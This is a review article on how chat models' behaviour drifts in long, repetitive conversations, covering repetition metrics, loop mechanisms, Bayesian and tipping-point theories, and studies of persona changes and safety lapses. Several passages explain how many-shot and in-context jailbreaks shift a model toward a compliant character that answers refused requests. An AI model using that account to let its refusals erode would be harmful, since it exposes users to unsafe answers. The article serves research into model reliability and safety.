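# Behavioral drift in long monotonous conversations with language models

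## Monotonous conversations and what counts as drift

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and a chat model is a language model trained further to hold conversations. Drift is a change in a chat model's behavior over a conversation that would not appear if the same request were made in a fresh conversation. A monotonous conversation is a long one whose turns (messages from the user or the model) repeat or vary little in wording, topic or task. For example, someone might have a model label a thousand product reviews or check a ledger line by line, or a user might send only "hi" over and over, as in a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Such a conversation might push a model toward garbled text, a different character or weaker safety behavior. The repetition may cause such a change, but so may the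 length of the conversation or what the user and model said in it.

### How a chat model reads a conversation

A chat model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each one, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks a likely one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change during the conversation. So if a model answers the same question differently at turn 300 than at turn 1, the cause is either the context or randomness in how tokens were picked.

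According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the context normally keeps every message and reply in full. Products often shorten it, so the context may hold fewer turns than the conversation had. Chat apps may drop the oldest turns, and developers can remove the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns (Anthropic, *Context editing*). *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) compares several ways of trimming a long session. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long working sessions with coding assistants, and in 42 of them the software had compressed the context at least once.

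A model's earlier replies become part of its input and affect its later answers. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score over 2,973 conversations rose only from .550 to .577, but scores rose by .223 on tasks that ask for function calls and fell by .133 on coding tasks, where the model presumably needed its old code.

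After pretraining, a language model continues any text in the style of that text. Post-training gives it a default persona (the helpful assistant) and the habit of refusing certain requests, but it is unclear how firmly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from patterns in its training text. Refusals have a related weakness. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that common post-training methods score whole responses to fixed prompts, and prove that a good score on those prompts puts no useful limit on failures in other contexts. Two models can have identical training losses even if one never gives an unsafe reply in a long conversation and the other gives one at every turn.

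### Kinds of monotony and kinds of outcome

Monotony can enter a conversation in four ways:

- The user repeats a message.
- The examples in the context repeat. Researchers call one sample question with its answer a shot, and in a many-shot attack someone fills the context with shots so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse.
- The task repeats while its details change. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a model 400 ledger records, one per message, and wanted the same kind of four-field line back each time.
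- The model repeats itself, in the extreme case as a repetition loop, where it keeps producing the same or nearly the same text.

A conversation can be monotonous on the user's side, the model's side, or both, and controlling the user's messages doesn't determine how repetitive the model's replies will be. In Serval's ledger task, the repetition makes the model's answers nearly identical, so late in the run the context holds hundreds of similar lines that the model wrote. When a user keeps sending the same word, the model may still give varied replies, and then only the user's half of the context is monotonous.

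Degenerate text is output that has become repetitive, empty or incoherent. A persona change is a shift in the character the model presents. In one example from Ding and colleagues, a model named Python as its favorite programming language after a long coding session, though it would ordinarily deny having preferences. A safety lapse is a reply that breaks a rule the model normally keeps, such as an answer to a harmful request. Any of these outcomes can occur without the others. For example, neither repeating a refusal over and over nor naming a favorite programming language is a safety lapse. Ding and colleagues also found that the sessions that shifted the persona improved the model's tool use when it continued the same task, which they attributed to the useful information still in the context.

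Some of the best-controlled experiments count wrong answers on dull tasks rather than measuring any of these outcomes. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes context drift, the loss or corruption of relevant information, from alignment drift, a departure from the intended policies or values. An arithmetic error belongs with context drift. Such errors show that a long history can change a model's behavior, but they provide little evidence about whether refusals weaken too.

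### Measuring repetition and drift

Suppose a model gives two replies in a row, "Sure, here is the next one" and "Sure, here is the next item".

The simplest measure of repetition is the share of distinct word sequences. For pairs of adjacent words, this is the number of different pairs across all replies divided by the total number of pairs. If two replies each contain five different pairs and have four in common, there are six different pairs out of ten, and the share is 0.6. If the two replies were identical, the share would be 0.5. Ten identical replies would give 0.1 and a hundred would give 0.01, although the model is no more stuck after a hundred copies than after ten. The share also falls with length in ordinary prose, because pairs like "of the" keep recurring, so the measure is only fair for comparing texts of equal length.

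Another measure is the similarity of successive replies. One version divides the number of words that two replies share by the number that occur in either. Here the replies share five words out of seven, which gives 0.71, and identical replies would score 1. Word overlap misses paraphrase, so researchers often compare embeddings of the replies instead. An embedding is a list of numbers produced by a separate model, built so that the embeddings of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Similarity is then the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

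Neither number can show drift. A model that answers "yes" to two hundred yes-or-no questions looks extremely repetitive and may be right every time. To detect a change in behavior, researchers ask a probe question, a fixed question put at set points in the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask it once before the conversation begins and again at turn $t$, and compute

$$\text{drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\big)$$

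where $A_0$ and $A_t$ are the two answers and $E$ gives their embeddings. If the first answer had the embedding (1, 0) and the later one (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the drift 0.2. Real embeddings are far longer lists, but the arithmetic is the same.

The probe can distort this measurement because it becomes part of the context and breaks up the monotony. Ding and colleagues avoid this by asking the probe in a copy of the conversation, which they then discard. Noise can also distort the measurement, since even two fresh conversations can produce different answers. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* ran 60 of its edited conversations three times each at temperature zero, and only 43 gave the same kind of result every time. A drift of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much answers from fresh conversations usually differ.

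Dongre and colleagues measure drift differently, by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the next tokens with those that GPT-4.1 assigns in the same conversation. They report that the gap settles around a stable level. But the gap measures distance from another model, so it can be large in the first reply, and only its change over the turns is relevant to drift as defined here. Their controlled task also ran for only eight turns.

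### Repetition, length and content

Every repeated message also makes the context longer. After 200 rounds of the same question, the context holds 200 copies of the question and 200 answers, totaling thousands of tokens. The repetition, the earlier answers, or the length of the context could each cause an odd reply.

Models can become less accurate over a long conversation even when the history contains no errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and rewrote the history so that every earlier answer was correct. Accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, though very large models came close to perfect. When the researchers put wrong answers into a history of the same length, accuracy fell further, including in the very large models. Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on did not show this second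 drop.

Drift also depends on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each kind of topic. The models stayed within the range of the assistant persona when discussing coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), context length did not explain drift, but the experiment's pressure condition affected how well models kept to their constraints. Final contexts in that study averaged between about 4,300 and 20,000 tokens, depending on the model.

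A length-matched control, which is a conversation of equal length but varied content, separates the effect of repetition from that of length. For example, the same harmful request could be made in a fresh conversation, after 200 varied turns, and after 200 nearly identical turns. If the model complied in 2%, 5% and 9% of trials respectively (invented numbers), length would account for three percentage points of the increase and repetition for four. Without the varied conversation, all seven points would seem to come from repetition. The varied turns have to be as harmless as the repeated ones, because harmful content could itself change the compliance rate.

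Most existing controls of this kind were designed for a different question. Ding and colleagues compared a real coding session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. On a 0-to-3 scale of how well the model kept to its usual assistant manner, it scored an average of 0.72 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so no single history explains the drop. A study of monotony would need the duller conversation as the treatment, but here the filler control was, if anything, the duller of the two, and the model kept to its persona better after it.

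Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied cases in which a model wrongly carries something over from its earlier replies, such as a bug or an invented fact. They found this in about 14% of turns in a sample of real conversations. For the three most common types, they replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated encyclopedia passages or code of the same length, and every flagged case disappeared. This is strong evidence against length as the cause, but it is weakened somewhat because they retested only turns already flagged, some of which would probably have come out fine on any second attempt.

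The "Acknowledged" experiment also controlled for length. On a subset of 264 conversations, a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by .069, and the same word repeated to the length of the original reply raised them by .068, so the gain did not come from a shorter history. Li and colleagues caution that they matched the number of words rather than tokens, and that repeated filler is itself a regular pattern. The second caution is relevant to monotony because filling the context with one repeated word did not visibly harm the final answer. The difference between the two gains is uncertain by roughly .04 either way, so a modest effect is still possible.

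Researchers who have only logs of real conversations can try to separate the causes statistically. *DelusionEval* (2026) fits a model that uses context depth and how often the chatbot has already shown the behavior as predictors. The two tend to grow together in real conversations, so this method is weaker than an experiment.

### Exposure without drift

A model that never changes will still fail sooner or later if the conversation goes on long enough. Let $p$ be the chance of a failure in any one model turn. The chance of no failure in $n$ independent turns is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one is

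$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 2% over 20 turns, 18% over 200 and 63% over 1,000. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to work out how many turns a model lasts before failing. At this failure rate, the chance of no failures drops to one half after about 693 turns. Li and colleagues show in *TRACE* that, even if turns are not strictly independent, the total chance of failure is at least $1-(1-p)^n$ as long as the chance of failing at each turn, given no failure so far, is at least $p$.

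All of this comes from exposure. Drift means that $p$ itself rises, which can't be determined from the total. A model with a failure chance of 0.1% per turn for 100 turns and 0.5% for the next 100 fails at least once in about 45% of conversations, and so does a model with a constant 0.3% chance. Telling them apart requires looking at the hazard, which is the chance of a failure at a given turn among conversations that have had none so far.

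A rising hazard counts as drift only if the request has stayed equally hard, and Serval applies this test to his ledger task. One of the model's jobs was to flag any record whose code had appeared before. The hazard for this job rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards, while a simple running counter in the same replies showed no error in 8,000 steps. But the flagging job also got harder, because codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only turn up late in the run and were harder to recognize. The miss rate did not rise for codes from 5 or 40 steps back, where the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. False alarms on new codes did climb, from 1 of 3,860 to 39 of 3,740, but by then the model also had many more old codes to confuse them with.

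Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a task with 20 nearly identical steps, modeled on the marshmallow test for children. At each step the model could wait for a larger reward or take a small one and end the trial. The hazard, the chance that a model still waiting would take the small reward at a given step, was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It spiked at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and had a second, later peak for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. The trials mixed many conditions, including one that told the model to act as a child. When trials with different hazards are pooled, those with high hazards tend to end early, so the pooled hazard falls even if the hazard within each trial is constant. The later peaks are more informative because mixing constant hazards cannot produce a rise. Monotony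 is still only one possible explanation for them, since the model could see the step number and knew how much waiting remained.

Safety tests raise the same problem with far larger numbers. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests models with users who say they intend to treat themselves. It found that 26.4% of replies were unsafe at the model's first turn, 63.0% at its second and 53.1% at its third, and that 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. If failures at the three turns were independent, 87% of conversations would contain one, so the failures must cluster in the same conversations. The jump after the first turn is too large to be explained by a constant risk of failure at each turn. But the user's messages also changed from turn to turn, and the second message might have drawn just as many unsafe replies if it had opened a new conversation.

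*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) also found that the risk of a model contradicting itself under adversarial questioning varies over a conversation. Contradictions were more likely with abrupt changes in meaning between messages and less likely with gradual shifts in topic. A conversation in which almost nothing changes might therefore be one of the safer kinds, at least for consistency.

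## Theories of why repetition could change a model's behaviour

Theories of how earlier text affects later text differ on whether a monotonous conversation should be safer or riskier than a varied one. Researchers have proposed at least five models of this effect, most of them not designed for monotonous conversations. To get a prediction, one often has to apply a formula built for another purpose to a series of identical turns.

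### Loops as a chain of words

The simplest model ignores everything except the last word. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, treat a text generator as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next word depends only on the current word. A matrix $B$ holds these chances, with a row and a column for every word. The diagonal of $B^k$ gives the chance of being back at the same word after $k$ steps. Since a loop has to run twice before anything has repeated, they define the average repetition probability as

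$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \operatorname{tr}\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{(\zeta n)^k}\right)$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries, $n$ is the number of words in the vocabulary and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. If the software always picks the likeliest next word, each word has exactly one successor, so the first word to recur sends the text around the same cycle forever. In the formula, $\zeta n$ is then 1 and the sum can grow without limit.

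When the model chooses randomly among several words, the sum normally stays finite, and Fu and colleagues prove upper bounds on it. One bound rises with a word's inflow, which is the probabilities of moving to it from each other word, added together. A word that many others lead to is easy to return to, and each return is a chance to repeat. To lower the inflow, they merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single words and retrained the model. After merging, 18 to 20% of the words generated by a model trained on Wikipedia articles had already occurred shortly before. The share was 23 to 25% with the usual sampling methods and 59% when the model always chose the most likely word.

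The inflow account does worse on existing models. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, ran 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens, always choosing the most likely next token given the last two, and recorded where each run ended up. The endpoint reached most often ranked in the top tenth for inflow in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, but common words have high inflow simply because they are common. The endpoint came out ahead of the 50 words closest to it in frequency in only one of the 13 models.

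A model that arrives at a word doesn't necessarily keep repeating it. The Pythia and GPT-Neo model families were trained on the same text. All the Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models ended up most often at the line break, but only the Pythia models then kept producing it. So the training text alone doesn't determine whether a model gets stuck. These runs began with no preceding text, though, and in a companion study by Vera Zúñiga, just nine tokens of it changed the outcome drastically, so the results may not apply to conversations, which have thousands of tokens.

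The larger problem for a monotonous conversation is that, in a Markov chain, a phrase is no likelier to come next after occurring 100 times than after occurring once. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models that read the whole text, but only if the probabilities at each step deviate from the chain's by small, independent amounts that average zero. The theorem doesn't cover a hundred copies of a sentence, which would presumably push the probabilities in the same direction every time.

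### How long a loop lasts

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. At any point inside a loop, some candidate words would continue it and others would end it. If these two groups have total probabilities $a$ and $e$, the chance of staying is $a/(a+e)$.

Now suppose that each pass through a loop leads to another with a fixed probability $r$. The average number of passes is

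$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

which is 10 for $r$ = 0.9 and 100 for $r$ = 0.99. For a ten-word sentence, a 99% chance of staying at each word gives $r$ = 0.904 and about ten passes, while 99.9% gives about a hundred. A change in word probabilities that nobody would notice in an ordinary reply could therefore make a loop ten times as long.

Whether a model enters a repetitive loop can depend on one or two tokens. Lee and colleagues had a Llama model write 1,000 texts, found where each loop began, and replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's two most likely choices. The share of texts dominated by a loop fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with random sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% when the model always took the most likely token. In a chat, the user's next message interrupts the model's text, so a loop in one reply may not continue in the next. But if the user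 keeps sending the same message, the model returns to nearly the same point each time and could enter a loop there.

Lee and colleagues also report that the average probability of the repeated tokens rises as a loop continues, then levels off. This suggests that $r$ grows with the number of copies, which a chain without memory cannot reproduce.

### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe it as inference. The model starts with a prior probability for each kind of text it might be reading, and every example raises the probability of the kinds that predict it well. With two kinds, let $w_n$ be the probability that the model gives to the right one after $n$ examples. The odds are then

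$$\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

and the next example has probability $w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)P^-$. Here $P^+$ is the probability of an example under the kind of text that the examples really come from, $P^-$ is its probability under the alternative, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose that a model can act as its usual assistant or as a compliant character that answers harmful requests. The compliant character starts with a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. If each example in the context is twice as likely under the compliant character as under the assistant, and $K$ is 1, the odds double with every example. The compliant character's probability is about 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. The model would seem stable for several examples and then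 change quickly, even though the evidence built up at a constant rate.

If safety training cut the prior a hundredfold, to 0.001%, reaching even odds would take about 17 examples instead of ten. Arora and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the instruction-tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behavior than the base model but could still learn that behavior from examples. In small models they trained on artificial text, light fine-tuning also shifted the priors but mostly preserved the models' knowledge of each kind of text. Larger models needed more fine-tuning.

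The Bayesian law's fit to the data is weaker evidence about what goes on inside a model, because a model could follow such a curve without Bayesian updating. On the artificial text, Arora and colleagues fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had an average error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the next best formula. When they fitted whole curves, a logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian law.

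### Identical and harmless examples

Arora and colleagues derive their law for a context of identical examples, but they chose this assumption to simplify the algebra rather than to study monotony. In their law the hundredth copy counts for as much as the first, whereas an ideal reader would give later copies less weight. After ten copies of a message, an eleventh is nearly certain whichever character is speaking, so it should hardly change the odds between them.

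It should, however, change the odds that the text is the kind that repeats itself, so the law can produce a rising $r$, which a Markov chain can't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives repetitive text a 1% prior, and that another copy follows with probability 0.99 in repetitive text and 0.1 in ordinary text. The chance of another copy is then 11% at the start, 18% after one copy, 54% after two, 91% after three and 98% after four, so a loop of this kind would become harder to leave with each repetition.

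Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply Bayesian updating to attacks on models that read both images and text. They assume a safe mode and a harmful mode, and write the logarithm of the odds of the harmful mode as

$$L = L_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i - \sum_j \beta_j - \sum_{i<i'} \gamma_{ii'}$$

$L_0$ is the starting value, which safety training lowers. Each harmful example adds $\alpha_i$, each benign one subtracts $\beta_j$, and the last sum subtracts an amount for every pair of harmful examples that overlap. Ten near copies of a harmful example should therefore raise the total less than ten varied ones would.

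Taken literally, the correction for overlap fails in long contexts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. Suppose each example adds 0.69 to the log-odds, which doubles the odds, and each pair of copies subtracts 0.05. The total peaks at about 5.2 after 14 or 15 copies, short of the 6.9 needed to raise a prior probability of 0.1% to even odds. At 29 copies the total turns negative, which would mean that 29 harmful examples make the model safer than none. Zhang and colleagues state the correction for contexts of a fixed size. For a long run of copies, the added evidence would have to level off rather than fall.

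The evidence for two modes comes from the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B. Grouping these states into two clusters gave a better balance of fit and simplicity than using one, three or four. But the experiment also varied the examples in the context, so the two clusters may reflect two kinds of input rather than two modes.

Harmless examples have little effect if both characters would answer them in the same way. A thousand ledger entries would then leave the odds of a refusal unchanged. But small differences between the characters can add up. Suppose the usual assistant mistakenly declines 1% of harmless requests and the compliant character declines none. Each answered request multiplies the odds of the compliant character by 1/0.99. If its probability starts at 0.1%, 200 answered requests raise it to about 0.7%, and reaching even odds takes nearly 700. If the model keeps refusing instead,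 each refusal is evidence for the usual assistant, and the next refusal should become more likely.

Harmless examples can also lower a model's performance. When Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that adds eight harmless examples to the context, the average benchmark score of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B fell from 79.1 to 76.8.

### Drift that settles

In the Bayesian accounts, nothing pulls a model back except evidence for its usual behavior. Dongre and colleagues propose a restoring force. They write the gap between a model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's as

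$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic change from turn $t$ to the next, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the user's goal. If $g_t$ is positive for small gaps and negative for large ones, the gap moves toward an equilibrium $D^*$.

For example, suppose that the gap moves halfway to 10 each turn. Starting from zero and without noise, it goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75. If a single reminder lowers the gap by 1, that effect halves with each later turn. If a reminder with the same effect arrived every turn, the gap would settle at 8.

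Their controlled task asked a model for three formal bullet points while the user pressed it to become more conversational. In a second experiment, models played customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service, and some runs included a reminder of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in the gap,

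$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

and took $D^* = -a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders lowered this value from 20.4 to 17.6. A judge model's ratings also rose, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale across the models. In some runs the drift resumed after a reminder, as it does in the halving example.

A negative slope $b$ is weak evidence of a restoring force. Part of each measured gap is noise, so a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one even if the underlying gap is slowly growing. Runs of around ten turns would also be too short to show slow growth. Dongre and colleagues' bound on the distance from equilibrium can also fall below zero, which is impossible for a distance. The bound is a sum that includes $(\epsilon - \bar\delta)/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest possible noise, $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the reminders, and $\lambda$ is a number between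 0 and 1. When the reminders are strong, this term is negative and eventually makes the whole sum negative. They offer the bound as an aid to interpretation, not a universal proof.

For a monotonous conversation, this model of drift predicts that drift appears early and then levels off. This seems reasonable if the same message arrives each turn, but the model calculates the next turn's drift from the current drift, with no separate term for the number of copies of the message in the context. Drift could also level off at a point where behaviour is poor. A reminder both restates the goal and breaks up the repetition, so a test would need to compare it with an irrelevant message of the same length to tell which of these helps.

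### Drift that tips

Two other researchers, the George Washington University physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, expect a sudden change. They published a formula for predicting it in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. The formula got 18 out of 19 correct on seven models from three companies, according to Российская газета's *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (2026). Johnson and Huo (2026) had given the same score in May in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*.

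The idea began with a single attention head, the part of a model that weighs earlier tokens against each other, in Johnson and Huo (2025), *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*. It represents pieces of text as vectors and compares them by their dot product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. Let $B$ be the average vector of good answers, $D$ that of bad answers, and $P_i$ the pieces of the conversation so far. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give the number of good phrases before the first bad one as

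$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B/T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B/T}}$$

rounded up to a whole number, with $T$ a scaling constant. If the conversation aligns more with the bad answers, the output is bad from the start. If it aligns more with the good ones, the output starts well. But good phrases can align more closely with bad answers than with one another, so that $B \cdot D$ exceeds $B \cdot B$, and then each good phrase brings the tipping point nearer. Otherwise good output can remain stable.

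In one illustration, the prompt is at (0.4, −0.3), good answers are at (0.8, 0) and bad answers are at (0.9, 0.5). The prompt's dot product is 0.32 with the good answers and 0.21 with the bad ones, so the output starts well. With $T = 1$, the formula gives about one good phrase before the output turns bad.

Under this formula, an exchange that doesn't tip in its first reply never tips just by repeating identical rounds, apart from rounding effects. When tipping is possible, each good phrase already in the context lowers $n^*$ by exactly 1, and each copy of the user's message raises it by a fixed amount, say 5. If every reply has three good phrases, the first reply ends before the tipping point. Before the second reply, the two messages have added 10 and the earlier phrases have subtracted 3, so that reply can contain seven good phrases before tipping. The third can contain nine. Repeating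 a message that aligns with bad answers doesn't cause a later tip either, because the output is bad from the beginning.

### How far the tipping formula carries

Johnson and Huo tested seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, none of them trained as chat assistants. For loaded questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", the formula correctly predicted whether the output would turn bad immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 when two borderline cases are excluded.

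In the February 2026 tests on six of the models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, only three more than always predicting an immediate tip. The immediate cases also agree by construction. The method generates one token and predicts an immediate tip if the text is now closer to the bad answers, and the observed tipping point at the token level comes from the same comparison. Only the five delayed cases really test the formula, and it was right about three of them. In a more independent check, Claude and human readers classified whole sentences as good or bad. Their labels agreed with the vectors in 16 of 18 cases, and both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat."

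Johnson and Huo had no access to the internal vectors of commercial chatbots, so they compared the formula's general features with tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o replies to risky prompts were harmful. This comparison doesn't test the timing the formula predicts. The theory is also simplified. The derivation in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) leaves out token positions and uses one effective attention head per layer. The February formula doesn't include positions either, so a message from 200 turns ago counts as much as the latest one.

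Their data on long conversations are more relevant here. They analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of a bad reply rose with the share of earlier content that had been bad (odds ratio 4.7) and after a bad message from the user (2.7). Conversation length had no clear effect (1.04, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.17). This is evidence that content rather than length was the cause, at least among these users. However, we can learn little about repetition from it, and the analysis used labels on the messages instead of the formula's vectors.

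Johnson and Huo argue that no competing account predicts this order of odds ratios. But the size of an odds ratio depends on the unit of its predictor, and a share of a whole conversation isn't directly comparable to one message. The Bayesian accounts also predict that earlier bad content makes later bad content more likely.

### The assistant as an unfinished character

The blogger nostalgebraist offers an informal explanation in the 2025 essay *the void*. A base model continues a text by inferring what kind of writer or character is speaking. Developers asked it to continue the words of a helpful AI assistant, a character that barely existed in its training text, and specified little about the character's inner life. The model therefore has to fill the gaps from other sources, including stories about AI and the conversation so far.

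This resembles Bayesian updating over many possible characters. Post-training largely settles whether the assistant will help build a weapon, but leaves its moods and tastes much more open. Persona changes should therefore appear earlier and more often than safety lapses. The model that named Python as its favorite programming language after a coding session fits this pattern.

A monotonous conversation supplies few details about the character but suggests a situation. A model that has just received "hi" for the two-hundredth time could reasonably continue the text as a test, a joke or a story about a machine stuck in a loop. The result might differ between models, and between "hi" and a ledger entry, even over the same number of turns. This account is weak because one can usually find a character to fit whatever happened. To test it, researchers would have to name the likely situations in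 advance and choose repeated messages that suggest different ones.

### Where the predictions disagree

The theories predict different curves as copies accumulate. In a Markov chain, the chance of another pass through a loop is the same after 100 copies as after one. In Dongre and colleagues' model, drift rises early and then levels off. Under Arora and colleagues' law, it can stay near zero for a long time before rising steeply. A flat result over ten turns would be consistent with all three.

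The theories also differ on whether varied examples affect behaviour more than repeated ones in conversations of equal length. Under Arora and colleagues' law, ten copies of a harmful example have the same effect as ten different ones that are equally informative. Zhang and colleagues expect the varied examples to have a larger effect. If the assistant is an unfinished character, the copies could have the larger effect, because the repetition is itself a strange event that the model has to account for.

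Interrupting the repetition with an unrelated message would also help distinguish the accounts. The message should break a Markov loop at once. In Dongre and colleagues' model, its effect fades over the next few turns and the gap returns to its old level. In the Bayesian accounts, the message leaves the odds unchanged. If ten examples had each doubled the odds, it would take ten examples that each halve them to undo the effect.

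The theories disagree most about whether harmless repetition weakens refusals. The tipping formula predicts no weakening when the first reply is safe and the rounds are identical. Bayesian updating allows a slow change, but only if answering dull requests is slightly more typical of a compliant character. Neither formula predicts that refusals would fall sharply after 200 identical harmless turns but hold after 200 varied ones, though such a result could fit the idea of an unfinished character.

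## Measurements of text loops

The simplest kind of monotony to study is a repetition loop within a single reply, where the model writes every copy of the repeated text itself. These loops also provide the most direct measurements of how the probability of another copy changes as copies accumulate.

### The self-reinforcement effect

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web texts by up to 200 tokens. When the software always took the most likely token, 74% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.3% of human texts. Sampling at random from all the model's probabilities cut this to 0.2% but produced gibberish, because there are tens of thousands of unlikely tokens and together they get picked fairly often.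 As a compromise, they proposed nucleus sampling (top-p), which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Only 0.4% of texts ended in a loop when the threshold was 0.95.

They also noticed that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this rise in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one 100 times in a row as input to a model trained on Wikipedia articles. On the second copy, over 90% of the tokens were more likely than on the first. For example, "oranges" is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The average probability kept climbing with further copies and then leveled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences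 that had a high probability under the model to begin with, which includes most of what the model writes.

Repetition itself is responsible for this narrow effect. Length is not a plausible cause of the rise, since a longer context would not by itself make a model more likely to produce one particular sentence.

The effect is just as clear in newer models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences and lines of structured text up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven chat and reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the median probability of the next token in the repeated text was above 99.8% in ten of the eleven models, and above 99.99% in five. But they fed in the copies as plain text, without the markers that separate messages in a chat.

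### Copying inside the network

Some attention heads specialize in copying. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits Olsson and colleagues with identifying these "induction heads" in 2022. If a text contains "The South Crater is located on the southern edge" and the model has just written "The South" again, an induction head finds the earlier "South", picks up the word that followed it, and raises the probability of "Crater". Once the model has written "Crater", the head can do the same for "is". This is useful in ordinary text because it lets a model reuse a name or a format from earlier in the context.

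Individual neurons also contribute to repetition. In 2025, Hiraoka and Inui found "repetition neurons" and changed the probability of a repeated token by altering these neurons' activity. In further work with Doan, they switched off neurons in selected layers, which reduced repetition while preserving in-context learning. This suggests that looping and in-context learning rely on partly separate mechanisms, though both involve copying.

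A third mechanism involves attention. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering) attends mostly to the first few tokens of the context and to the latest ones. Once a loop fills the recent text, the model attends mainly to copies of the same passage, which makes another copy more likely. In deep loops, the model's internal state at a given word was almost identical from one cycle to the next. However, the paper observed loops that were already under way, mostly in one 14-billion-parameter model, and the repetition could have partly caused the concentrated attention.

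### Repetition as a fallback

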